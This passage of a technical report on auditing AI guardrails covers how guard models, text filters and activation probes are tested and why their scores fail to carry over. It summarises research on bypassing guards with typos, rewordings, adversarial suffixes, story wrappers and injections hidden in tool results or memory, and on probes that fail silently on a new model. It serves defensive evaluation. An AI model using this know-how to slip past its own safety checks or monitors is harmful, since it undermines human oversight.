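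An auditor needs to vary the prompts' age and style independently to separate leakage from difficulty. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the guardrail would catch under each explanation, in rounded figures.

| Prompts | If leakage explains the fall | If difficulty explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Published, in the usual public style | 90% | 90% |
| New, in the usual public style | 30% | 90% |
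| Published, in a respectable setting | 90% | 30% |
| New, in a respectable setting | 30% | 30% |

Young's study covers roughly the top and bottom rows, where the two explanations predict the same result. The second row would be the easiest to add. For each public prompt, writers would produce a new one that makes an equally harmful request just as directly, and people who had not seen any guard's verdicts would label both. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the new prompts too, leakage would be a poor explanation.

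Test prompts also have to be new to the guard being tested. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts, and takes this as evidence of memorisation. But the 200 prompts come from JailbreakBench, which Young counts among the public collections, so they may not have been new to the detector. They may also test a different skill. JailbreakBench contains direct requests for harmful content, and a detector trained to find hidden instructions could miss all of them without having memorised anything.

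Under either explanation, 85.3% gives developers a bad forecast of how the guardrail will handle harmful requests in a respectable setting. But the remedy depends on the cause. Keeping test items secret would fix leakage but wouldn't help if the test contains only easy prompts.

### Altered and adversarial prompts

Another way to get fresh inputs is to alter old ones. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) started with 100 very harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. They gave several altered versions of each to 13 guard models and to two versions of a general-purpose model acting as a guard. Both researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, where they also built GuardBench.

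Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for 56% of guard-model downloads on Hugging Face at the time, missed one of the 100 harmful prompts in their original form. It missed 20 when each prompt contained its most damaging typing error, 32 when the researchers reworded the prompts indirectly, and 54 when they added a single short piece of text chosen by a search program. Attacks of this last kind succeeded 44.5% of the time on average across the 15 models tested. A somewhat longer addition succeeded at least 81% of the time against every model.

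With typing errors added, IBM's four Granite Guardian models flagged between 7% and 62% of harmless prompts, compared with 1% to 3% before. They had apparently learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of danger. At the online shop, this would mean blocking customers who type badly on their phones. The models missed at most five in 100 harmful prompts with typing errors, so they would have looked like the clear winner in a test that left out harmless prompts.

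Bassani and Sanchez also ran a test that comes close to separating leakage from difficulty. They took a published attack that wraps a request in a story, and rewrote the wrapper while keeping its logic. Counting only the most effective version of the wrapper for each prompt, they found that the Granite models missed 0% to 2% of prompts with the original wrapper and 29% to 98% with the new one. They conclude that these models may have been trained on the original wrapper or something like it.

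That explanation is plausible, but the new wrapper was also stronger in general. Misses rose for 14 of the 15 models, including one Nvidia guard whose miss rate went from 9% to 97%, and most of these models have no reported training on such attacks. The results on harmless prompts are better evidence. Three of the four Granite models flagged at least 92% of them in the original wrapper, which suggests that these models had learned to recognise the wrapper instead of the request inside it.

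A test of a hundred blatant English prompts can show that a guard fails, but the researchers warn that a guard that passes may still miss subtler prompts.

### Ordinary text around the request

A guard's verdict can also change when nobody is attacking it. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. The guard may receive the question alone or with the documents attached, depending on where the developer connects it.

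*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements for Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and for two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss, instructed to act as guards. The study used 6,795 harmful questions and attached five harmless Wikipedia passages to each. It also collected 54,179 answers from eight models to test the guards on outputs.

On inputs, adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The average miss rate rose by about seven points. On outputs, 8.4% of verdicts changed. Since the answers had no labels, the team judged 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

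The guards also ranked very differently on inputs and outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guard on inputs but the least stable on outputs, where about 15% of its verdicts changed. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on inputs, where 24% of its verdicts changed, but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on outputs. A developer who uses input results to choose a guard for checking outputs could easily pick the least stable one.

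The amount of added text made little difference. GPT-oss-20B changed 12.4% of its verdicts on outputs when one passage was added, and 15.5% when eight were. Telling the guards to concentrate on the request, or letting GPT-oss reason for longer, helped only slightly. Retrieving fewer documents is therefore not a reliable fix. When checking inputs, a developer may be able to avoid the problem by sending the guard only the customer's message, but the guard then couldn't find instructions hidden in the documents, so the documents would need a separate check.

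She and colleagues measure stability rather than accuracy. A guard that called every text safe would never change a verdict, so an auditor should report the miss rate and the false alarm rate along with how often verdicts change.

### Newer versions of the same guard

Installing the vendor's latest release may not solve these problems. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 items covering eight fields, including finance, law and social media. They derived the items from over 150 real policy documents. They found that newer guards in a series cover more kinds of risk but can do worse on common ones.

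The evidence for this finding is narrow, despite the number of guards. It comes from four versions of Llama Guard on one part of the benchmark, which covers 23 risk categories based on Instagram's rules. Average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. On hate speech, F1 fell from 0.777 in Llama Guard 3, the best version, to 0.734 in Llama Guard 4. A developer would probably accept this small loss in return for such large gains elsewhere.

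The benchmark's full results show a much bigger loss on items based on the EU's data-protection law, where Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of violations, the larger Llama Guard 3 caught 25% and Llama Guard 4 caught 3%. On personnel matters at service companies, recall fell from 39% in version 2 to 24% in version 4. Meta may have narrowed its policy on purpose, since most buyers don't use Llama Guard to enforce data-protection law. But a company that did would have lost nearly all of that protection by upgrading, while an average over social media risks would have shown an improvement. A developer therefore needs results for each category its own policy covers before replacing a guard.

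Kang and colleagues also found that most guards did better on conversations than on single requests, by more than five points of F1 on average in coding and cybersecurity. Earlier turns of a conversation probably help because they reveal what the user wants, unlike the encyclopedia passages that made guards unreliable.

### The same policy in two languages

Changing the language of the policy can also change the verdict, even when the text under review stays the same. Mozilla.ai, which builds open-source AI tools, tested this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* with 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, each written in both English and Farsi. Three models answered the questions, and three guards judged every answer twice, once under a policy in English and once under the same policy in Farsi.

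| Guard | Answers with clearly different verdicts under the two policies |
|---|---|
| Glider | 36% to 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10% to 21% |
| FlowJudge | 0% to 3.3% |

The ranges cover the three models that wrote the answers. Glider and FlowJudge score answers on a five-point scale, where a clear difference means two points or more. GPT-5-nano only classifies an answer as following the policy or not, so any change counts as a clear difference.

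A buyer who looked only at consistency would choose FlowJudge, the guard most likely to approve a bad answer in Farsi. FlowJudge scored nearly everything high, with averages from about 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5, so its scores had little room to vary. They were also higher than the human reviewer's, especially in Farsi. For Farsi answers from one of the models, Mistral Small, the reviewer's average was 3.55 and FlowJudge's was above 4.6 under both policies.

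The numbers are rough because the study had only one human reviewer, who was also one of its authors, and ran Glider and FlowJudge only once. Some of Glider's disagreements might have appeared even if it had judged the same answers twice under the English policy. Running that comparison would give a baseline to subtract. Still, random variation would have to be enormous to account for the entire 36% to 53% rate.

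Some failures have little to do with language. Telling a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy sounds harmless under a general safety policy but could put the person in danger. Pakzad (2026) adds in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that a guard that only reads text can't tell whether a law is still in force or an aid organisation exists. In a demonstration with 35 participants, giving the guards tools such as web search left 90% of the verdicts unchanged, partly because one of the two models behind them rarely used the tools.

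### Hidden test sets

The most direct defence against leakage is to keep the test items secret. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, does this for whole AI systems, and the same design would work for guardrails. It has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, and each set has 1,000 per hazard category. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice prompts, and developers can ask for the rest. The official prompts stay confidential, and MLCommons keeps more in reserve to rotate in.

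Comparing a guard's scores on the practice and official prompts could also help settle the argument over Young's results. The two sets are of the same kind and should be about equally hard, so a guard that did much better on the practice prompts probably trained on them.

A test is harder for others to check when its prompts are secret. Readers can question Young's labels only because some of the prompts are public. If the refund request had been in a secret set, it would have lowered the score of every guard that sensibly allowed it, and nobody outside would have known. The Joint Research Centre team has withheld its altered prompts for safety reasons, so others can't repeat its test exactly.

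A second organisation could check a random sample of the labels under a confidentiality agreement. The test's owner could also publish items when it retires them.

Hidden test items don't stay secret forever. To test a guard that runs on the vendor's servers, the tester has to send the vendor every prompt, and the vendor may keep those prompts, whether or not it means to train on them. Hidden items therefore need replacing much sooner for hosted guards than for guards a tester can download and run privately.

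### Test sets that change over time

Even a secret test set becomes outdated, because attackers change their methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, arranged 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests by date, from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. These figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect for attacks in 2026, but a developer relying on a year-old test should expect the miss rate to have risen since.

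Renewing a test makes its scores hard to compare. If one guard scored 90% on the spring edition and another scored 84% on the autumn edition, the second guard might be worse or the autumn prompts might be harder. The tester can find out by running the first guard, unchanged, on the autumn edition too. This adds to the cost, and it works only if the old version is still available, which hosted guards' old versions often aren't.

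*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it takes to update a guardrail for a new kind of threat. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a guardrail. When customers' traffic revealed a new threat, staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours collecting examples and retraining the guardrail. An automated system now does this in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. About eight of those hours are spent writing and checking some 4,000 examples, so a laboratory that only wanted new test items could finish sooner. The system failed on an attack in a language for which little training text exists, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

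### Tests on the buyer's own traffic

Ming and colleagues also drew most of their test items from live customer traffic, which is the closest match to the inputs a guard receives in use. On six public benchmarks, Qwen3Guard 8B had F1 scores of 68 to 96. On the traffic sets, it scored 78 to 93 for three new ways of disguising a harmful request, but only 21 for false claims about territorial sovereignty. The low score probably reflects a difference in policy, since a guard isn't meant to flag a category its vendor never included.

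The higher scores suggest that Qwen3Guard copes with at least some unfamiliar disguises, which is slight evidence that leakage doesn't fully explain its fall in Young's test. But these are F1 scores, which can be high even when a guard wrongly flags many harmless requests. Sangfor's own earlier guard had an F1 of 84 on one of these sets while flagging 67% of the harmless requests. The comparison also favours Sangfor, because the team chose threats that its guard had missed and then trained the guard on them. The latest version's scores of 96 to 99 show that the retraining worked, but they don't show that a buyer with different traffic should prefer it. The team has also published its test sets, so other vendors may soon train on them.

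Piet and colleagues consider testing on model providers' traffic the most accurate method but rule it out because of privacy restrictions. A developer can more easily test on traffic from its own product. The online shop already holds its customers' messages, and if its privacy terms allow, it can test a downloaded guard on them without sending them to anyone.

Running a guardrail on a random sample of a shop's past messages is a quick way to measure false alarms. If it flags 30 out of 1,000 messages, an employee can read those 30 in less than an hour and count the mistakes. Measuring misses this way takes far more work because harmful messages are so rare, and past messages can't include attacks that nobody has tried on the shop yet.

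The shop would do better to measure false alarms on its own messages, and misses on a hidden, regularly renewed test set covering the harms in its policy. In both tests, the guard should get the same input it would get in the product, including any retrieved pages and all the languages customers use.

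## Whether the evidence carries over to a new model: guardrails that read text

Suppose the online shop has measured its guardrail's false alarms on its own messages and its misses on a hidden test set, and then replaces the underlying model. Only some of those results remain valid. Splitting the chance of harm into the steps that lead to it helps show which ones.

### The chance of harm, step by step

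If a product has an input check and an output check, an attack succeeds only if the input check misses the prompt, the model complies, and the output check misses the answer. The chance of harm is therefore

P(harm) = P(input check misses) × P(model complies | input check misses) × P(output check misses | input check misses and model complies)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The formula doesn't assume that the three failures are unrelated, because each chance applies only to the attacks that have got through so far. It does assume that the checks only block or pass text and never rewrite it.

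In an invented example, 1,000 attacks arrive at the same guardrail in front of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the input check misses | 100 | 100 |
| Missed attacks that the model complies with | 20 | 80 |
| Harmful answers that the output check stops | 15 | 40 |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 5 | 40 |

With the same guardrail, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5% for model A and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4% for model B, which is eight times as high. Model B complies four times as often, and the output check misses half of its harmful answers instead of a quarter, because model B writes in a style that the check's training did not cover.

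On a fixed set of prompts, only the input check's miss rate stays the same when the model changes. An auditor who tested with model A could correctly report a 10% miss rate for the input check in both products, but a reported 0.5% chance of harm would be badly wrong for the product with model B.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this independence by placing the same safeguards around two older open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. With either model, their guard model blocked 98% of plain harmful requests and 96% of prompts from an automated attack. Two simpler filters that read only the prompt also had the same block rates for both models, while the block rates of probes, which read the model's activations, differed.

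These figures hold only while the attacks stay the same, and attackers may adapt to a new model. On Vicuna, the automated attack succeeded against the guard model 3% of the time, compared with 19% for an attack in which a language model kept rewriting its own attempts.

### Why overall rates can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying two published rates is not a reliable substitute for testing the guardrail and the model together, because the model may be more or less likely to comply with the attacks that the guardrail misses. If the input check misses 10% of attacks and the model complies with 20% of all attacks, the product is 2%, or 20 harmful answers per 1,000 attacks before the output check. The actual number could be anywhere from 0 to 100, depending on how many of the 100 attacks that the input check misses are among the 200 that the model complies with.

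For two safeguards that receive the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact chance that both fail:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. The same formula works for an input check and a model's own refusals. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the square root is 0.12. If the true rate of both failing is 0.10, instead of the 0.02 that multiplying the two rates gives, the correlation is 0.08 / 0.12, or about 0.67. That is the highest correlation possible with these two rates, though it may look moderate. Multiplying the rates gives the true joint rate only when the correlation is zero.

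The error can go in either direction. In the comparison described earlier, Wang and colleagues sent the same 1,000 jailbreak prompts to Llama 3 and Vicuna, with Llama Guard as an input check that missed 56.3% of the prompts. The table applies the formula to their figures, assuming each model would have given the same answers with and without the check.

| | Llama 3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without the check | 7.8% | 47.4% |
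| Harmful answers predicted by multiplying | 4.4% | 26.7% |
| Harmful answers measured with the check | 6.2% | 19.4% |
| Compliance on prompts the check missed | 11% | 34% |
| Compliance on prompts the check blocked | 4% | 64% |

Multiplying predicts too little harm with Llama 3 and too much with Vicuna, so no single correction would fix both errors. The last row also shows why the same blocks prevented about 17 times as many harmful answers with Vicuna. The harm an input check prevents equals the share of prompts it blocks times the model's compliance rate on those prompts. This is 43.7% × 4%, or under two percentage points, for Llama 3 and 43.7% × 64%, or 28 points, for Vicuna.

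Adding more safeguards makes prediction even harder. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined six safeguards, leaving out the strong guard model, and attacked the combination. When they had attacked each safeguard separately, 47% of the harmful requests got past all six. When they attacked the combination, 57% got through. The best single safeguard let 65% through, so adding the other five reduced successful attacks by about 7 percentage points, rather than the 17 or so predicted from the separate tests.

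False alarms were also more common than expected. Judging from the separate tests, all seven safeguards together would refuse 60 of 100 harmless requests, but they refused 83. Some of these safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and in combination these changes can cause refusals that no single safeguard causes alone. A developer who combines several guardrails therefore has to test the combination.

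### Do a guardrail and a model of the same family share blind spots?

If a guard model and the underlying model come from the same family, the same disguised requests might fool both. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that such overlap can cause correlated failures and calls for ways to measure it.

There is good evidence that language models in general make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

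In the larger set, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 points and sharing an architecture by about 8, but unrelated models still agreed far more often than chance. More accurate models also agreed more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A developer who buys a guard from a different company may therefore reduce the overlap, but much of it will remain.

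Taking a majority vote among several guards may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

A guard usually returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so two guards that are both wrong about a text always agree. An auditor therefore needs to know how often they are wrong about the same text, and how often the underlying model complies with a harmful request that the guard misses. The multiple-choice results in these studies make a shared weakness plausible, but they measure something slightly different and can't provide either rate.

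Some requests may also be easier to get past any safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on Vicuna with no safeguards, and success on each request had a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Differences in how easily Vicuna answered each request accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards, excluding pairs that involved the guard model. With Llama 2, the figure was only 34%. Joint failures are therefore weak evidence that two safeguards share a flaw, unless the auditor also measures how easily each request succeeds without a safeguard.

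Kim and colleagues studied a situation somewhat closer to an output check, in which language models judged other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer when it would have given that answer itself. An output check might similarly approve harmful text from a related model, but this needs testing on actual guardrails because an output check judges whether an answer is harmful rather than correct.

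### TRACE: prompts, reasoning and answers

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test. The team gave 1,993 English and Chinese prompts to four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models were Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and two versions of these with their tendency to refuse largely removed. The team then tested 18 guardrails on the 5,000 usable results, each made up of a prompt, a reasoning trace and a final answer. Three other language models labelled the texts by majority vote, and people reviewed the cases where none of the majority had quoted verifiable evidence.

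The table gives average F1 scores, calculated from the published results, by the family on which each guardrail was built.

| Base family | Guardrails | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 8 | 87.0 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS | 1 | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Mistral | 1 | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama | 6 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 59.8 |
| Gemma | 2 | 54.9 | 56.5 | 54.1 |
| All | 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |

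Fourteen of the 18 guardrails did best on prompts, next best on answers and worst on reasoning. WildGuard, the one built on Mistral, scored 86 on prompts and 60 on reasoning. A developer who switches to a model that shows its reasoning to users would be wrong to rely on the guardrail's prompt score.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model's abilities are a key reason why Qwen-based guardrails do well. That may be partly right, but Nvidia's guard is a strong counterexample. Nvidia built it on Llama 3.1, the same base as the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and trained it on about 515,000 examples. It beat Llama Guard 3 by 13 to 15 points at every stage and roughly matched the Qwen average. The Qwen-based guards are also newer than most of the others. Their makers trained them on 200,000 to 2.8 million examples, compared with about 14,000 for the first Llama Guard and 10,500 for ShieldGemma.

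Training can make a large difference even when the base model is the same. Qwen3Guard 8B and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard 8B both started from Qwen3 8B and score 88 on prompts, but on reasoning YuFeng-XGuard scores 84 and Qwen3Guard scores 76. YuFeng-XGuard had more than twice as many training examples, though Wu and colleagues note that data quality and training details may also have contributed.

The benchmark may favour some Qwen-based guardrails. Its unsafe prompts come from the S-Eval collection, and Alibaba trained one of the guardrails, Octopus, on S-Eval data. One of the three models that labelled the texts was also a Qwen model, so its mistakes may have matched those of Qwen-based guardrails. Together, these differences explain the pattern at least as well as model family does.

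TRACE also allows a direct check for same-family blind spots, because Wu and colleagues scored the guardrails separately on text from the Qwen and Gemma models. A blind spot for Qwen's harmful answers should have lowered the Qwen-based guards' scores on Qwen's text. All eight of these guards did at least as well on Qwen's final answers as on Gemma's, averaging 81.9 against 80.4. They also scored slightly higher on average on Qwen's reasoning traces than on Gemma's, though Qwen3Guard 0.6B scored almost six points lower on Qwen's.

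F1 scores can't settle whether the two ShieldGemma guards, which Google built on Gemma, have a blind spot for Gemma's text. The guards averaged 58 on Qwen's answers and only 48 on Gemma's, which fits the theory. But Llama Guard 2, which is unrelated to Gemma, also scored almost nine points lower on Gemma's answers. All three guards flag a lot of safe text, and the F1 of such a guard depends heavily on how much of the text is harmful. For a guard that flagged everything, F1 would fall from 57 to 47 if the harmful share fell from 40% to 31%. Separate miss rates for the two models' text would settle the question.

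For six of the 18 guardrails, scores differed by no more than two points between Qwen's and Gemma's text, for both reasoning and answers. At the other extreme, WildGuard scored 56 on Qwen's reasoning and 67 on Gemma's. An output check's score may therefore carry over well or badly to a new model, and the check's family is a poor predictor of which will happen.

A more capable model can also make a guardrail's existing misses more dangerous. PolyGuard 8B's F1 on prompts was 91 overall but only 5 when the attacker had encoded the request. If the old underlying model could not decode such a prompt, missing it did little harm. A replacement that can decode it may comply, even though the input check's miss rate has not changed.

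### From chat to agent records

A new model often brings a new kind of product, such as an agent instead of an assistant that only answers questions. The guardrail may then have to judge the agent's log of messages, tool calls and results rather than a short exchange.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UNIGUARD* that several chat guardrails nearly stop working on agent records. On the ATBench benchmark, Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 7.3 and Qwen3Guard 4B had 8.3. Llama Guard's score implies that it caught only about one unsafe record in 25, unless nearly all of its flags were false. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 9.8 on ATBench, compared with 66 to 86 on eight tests of prompts and answers.

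The small Qwen3Guard's confidence scores also became unreliable on the agent records. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident a classifier is and how often it is right, was between 2 and 9 points on the chat tests and 49 points on the agent records. A developer who has people review only low-confidence verdicts could therefore miss many mistakes.

Pham and colleagues then retrained the small guard. They took 1,000 safety cases and wrote each one in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent record. The training rewarded the guard for representing different forms of the same case similarly internally, and penalised it for being more confident than its accuracy across the forms justified. F1 on ATBench rose to 66.4 and calibration error fell to 7.9 points, while average F1 on the chat tests dropped by only 0.35. Without the step that matched the different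 forms, F1 on ATBench was 42.6.

This suggests that developers don't need a huge guard for agents. But the agent records used in training were synthetic, and Pham and colleagues warn that good benchmark scores don't guarantee safety with new tools or policies. Specialised guards did not transfer well either. PolicyGuard 4B, which checks whether agents follow written policies, scored 87.6 on that kind of test but 7.1 on ATBench.

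*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a smaller decline for Llama Guard 3 8B. The guard missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of the injected instructions in a set of agent tasks, with false alarm rates of 9% and 10% respectively. Because the false alarm rates are similar, the comparison is fairly clear. The much worse result on ATBench comes from different texts and a different definition of unsafe behaviour, so neither that result nor the 46% is a general miss rate for agents. Both are still good reasons not to reuse a chat result when the product becomes an agent.

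### Experiments that vary the protected model

The most direct evidence comes from testing one guardrail with several models. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChannelGuard*, using teams of agents running on five models. Their guardrail, or gate, compares each sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocks text that is too similar. They placed it at six points, including the user's message, tool results and stored memory, and ran each kind of attack 30 times.

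The gate cut the success rate of direct attacks in the user's message from 80% to 3% with Qwen3 4B and from 77% to 10% with Llama 3.1 8B. With GPT-5, which also had Microsoft's Azure filter in front of it, the rate fell from 33% to 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reworded attacks got past the gate with all three models, succeeding about 60% of the time with or without it.

The team also recorded what stopped each of 90 attacks hidden in tool results or memory.

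| Model | Stopped without the gate | Succeeded without the gate | Stopped with the gate in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Azure filter 54, model 36 | 0 | Gate 32, Azure filter 22, model 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model 90 | 0 | Gate 36, model 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Model 90 | 0 | Gate 50, model 40 |
| Qwen3 4B | Model 84 | 6 | Gate 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Model 90 | 0 | Gate 90 |

The gate stopped 298 of the 450 attacks, but only six had succeeded without it, all with Qwen. Hossain and colleagues argue that the gate is still worth having because the developer keeps it after switching models or cloud providers. They call the protection a model or provider supplies "borrowed safety", since the developer may lose it by switching. Their argument is sound for attacks the gate can detect, but a developer who gives up a more resistant model has almost no protection against reworded attacks.

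The same text always gets the same verdict from this gate, but the underlying model can change which text reaches it. In one attack on stored memory, the gate blocked all 30 attempts with Qwen and Llama and none with GPT-5, though no attack succeeded with GPT-5 either. Hossain and colleagues think GPT-5's earlier steps may have changed the text that reached the memory. The fixed-prompt argument therefore doesn't cover checks on tool results or memory, even when the user's messages are the same.

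An input check on user messages should give the same verdicts when the underlying model changes, provided the messages and the guard stay the same. Auditors can use this to check the experiment itself. Huang and colleagues, whose research agent gained between 10 and 21 points in defence rate from one set of guards, also report scores for the guard on the user's request. Its F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across five underlying models. A fixed guard reading fixed requests should not vary that much, so something else may have changed, such as the model running the guard or the past cases in its memory. An auditor would have to find out before attributing the differences to the underlying model.

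The evidence on output checks is older. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guards on stored answers from ten models under jailbreak attack (*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, 2024). The table gives the lowest and highest F1 for five of the guards.

| Guard | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis Guard, defensive version | 31.2 (Llama 2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) |
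| MD-Judge | 55.6 (Llama 2) | 92.6 (Zephyr) |
| Llama Guard | 44.4 (Llama 2) | 74.6 (Koala) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.0 (OpenChat) | 88.9 (Qwen) |
| WildGuard | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) |

Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's answers generalise worse. Nvidia trained Aegis on answers from Mistral, for example, while WildGuard's training included answers from several models. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Llama Guard, which Meta trained on answers from Llama models, scored lowest on Llama 2's answers, as did seven of the other eight guards. Llama 2 refuses most attacks, so probably few of its answers were harmful, which lowers F1 even if a guard's error rates stay the same. The wide ranges are a good reason to test an output check on the new model's answers, but the guards themselves vary less than the ranges suggest.

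In the same study, the team replaced answers with a blank space, which is harmless whatever the prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank answers an average 63% probability of being safe after a harmless prompt and only 16% after a harmful one. Its output check evidently relies heavily on the prompt. So if a disguised prompt gets past one copy of Llama Guard checking the input, a second copy checking the output may be more likely to miss the harmful answer too.

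*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested defences that work on the prompt before the model answers, such as SmoothLLM. In 11 of the 30 combinations of defence and model, attacks succeeded more often than they did with no defence. The six models ranked in nearly the same order whichever defence was running, but the ranking of the defences changed from model to model. A good result for such a defence with one model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work with another.

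Few experiments cleanly isolate the effect of the protected model. Those described so far each cover two to ten models, most of them small or several years old. Hardly any report separate figures for how often the input check misses an attack, how often the model complies with the missed attacks, and how often the output check misses a harmful response. No published study appears to follow one commercial guardrail through successive versions of a current commercial model, which is the change most developers face.

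### What a developer can reuse

Old results can still greatly reduce the number of attacks the developer has to run on the new model. If the input check missed 100 of 1,000 stored attacks, the developer only has to send those 100 to the new model, because the check will block the other 900 again. If none of the 100 produces a harmful answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the rate of harmful answers among missed attacks. Multiplying by the 10% miss rate gives a bound of about 0.3% for all attacks, the same as 1,000 full runs without a failure would give. This bound applies only to attacks like those in the stored set, and it assumes the 10% miss rate is exact.

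The developer can then run the output check on any harmful answers from this test. If there are only 20, the developer will need more before trusting the check's miss rate. Measuring false alarms also requires a sample of harmless answers. The developer still needs a four-arm test to measure how much the whole guardrail contributes with the new model.

The table assumes that the guardrail's version, policy and threshold have not changed.

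| Evidence from the old model | After a change of model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input check's error rates on stored prompts | Reuse | The check reads the same text |
| Output check's error rates on stored answers | Reuse only to compare guardrails | The new model will write different answers |
| Input check's error rates on live messages | Check on a sample | Users and attackers may write differently |
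| Output check's error rates in the product | Check on a sample | Style and the share of harmful answers may change |
| Error rates of checks on tool results and memory | Check on a sample | The model affects which text reaches the check |
| Model's compliance on attacks that the input check misses | Produce anew | It depends directly on the model |
| Product's harm rate and the harm the guardrail prevents | Produce anew | Both depend on the model's compliance |
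| Results for guardrails that rewrite prompts or vote over answers | Produce anew | The effect depends on how the model responds |
| Chat results, if the product becomes an agent | Produce anew | The guardrail must judge a different kind of text |

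## Whether the evidence carries over to a new model: monitors that read internal activations

Unlike a text filter, a probe reads the underlying model's internal activations, and a new model produces different activations for the same prompt. An auditor therefore can't reuse the probe's earlier error rates, even those measured on stored prompts.

### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

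A linear probe takes the list from one layer, usually for the last token or as an average over several tokens, and computes a weighted sum. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, give the standard formula, which written out is

s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D

where the z's are the D activations and the w's are weights learned from labelled examples. If the score s is above a threshold, the probe flags the text.

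Suppose a model has only three activations, the probe's weights are 2, 1 and 0.5, w₀ is −0.5 and the threshold is zero. A prompt with activations 0.5, −1 and 2 scores 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the probe flags it.

Developers like probes mainly because they need little extra computation. The underlying model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B adds little more than 4,096 multiplications per prompt. A separate guard model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token it reads. Oldfield and colleagues argue that running a guard model on every request is wasteful when most requests are harmless. One compromise is to let a probe decide the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a guard model. Their own design uses only the underlying model's activations, and adds terms for combinations of them when a linear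 probe's result is uncertain. For some models and kinds of harmful prompt, the extra terms improve accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe.

### Why a probe is tied to its model

Qwen2.5 3B has 2,048 activations per token, so a probe with 4,096 weights can't run on it. This is the safer kind of failure because the software stops with an error and somebody notices.

Mistral 7B has the same number of layers and activations as Llama 3.1 8B, so a probe built for one runs on the other without an error. But the two models were trained separately, so the tenth activation in one need not mean the same thing as the tenth in the other. In the tiny example, suppose a new model computes the same three values in a different order: −1, 2 and 0.5. The score becomes −2 + 2 + 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the harmful prompt passes because the old weights are applied to the wrong values, even though the new model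 holds the same information.

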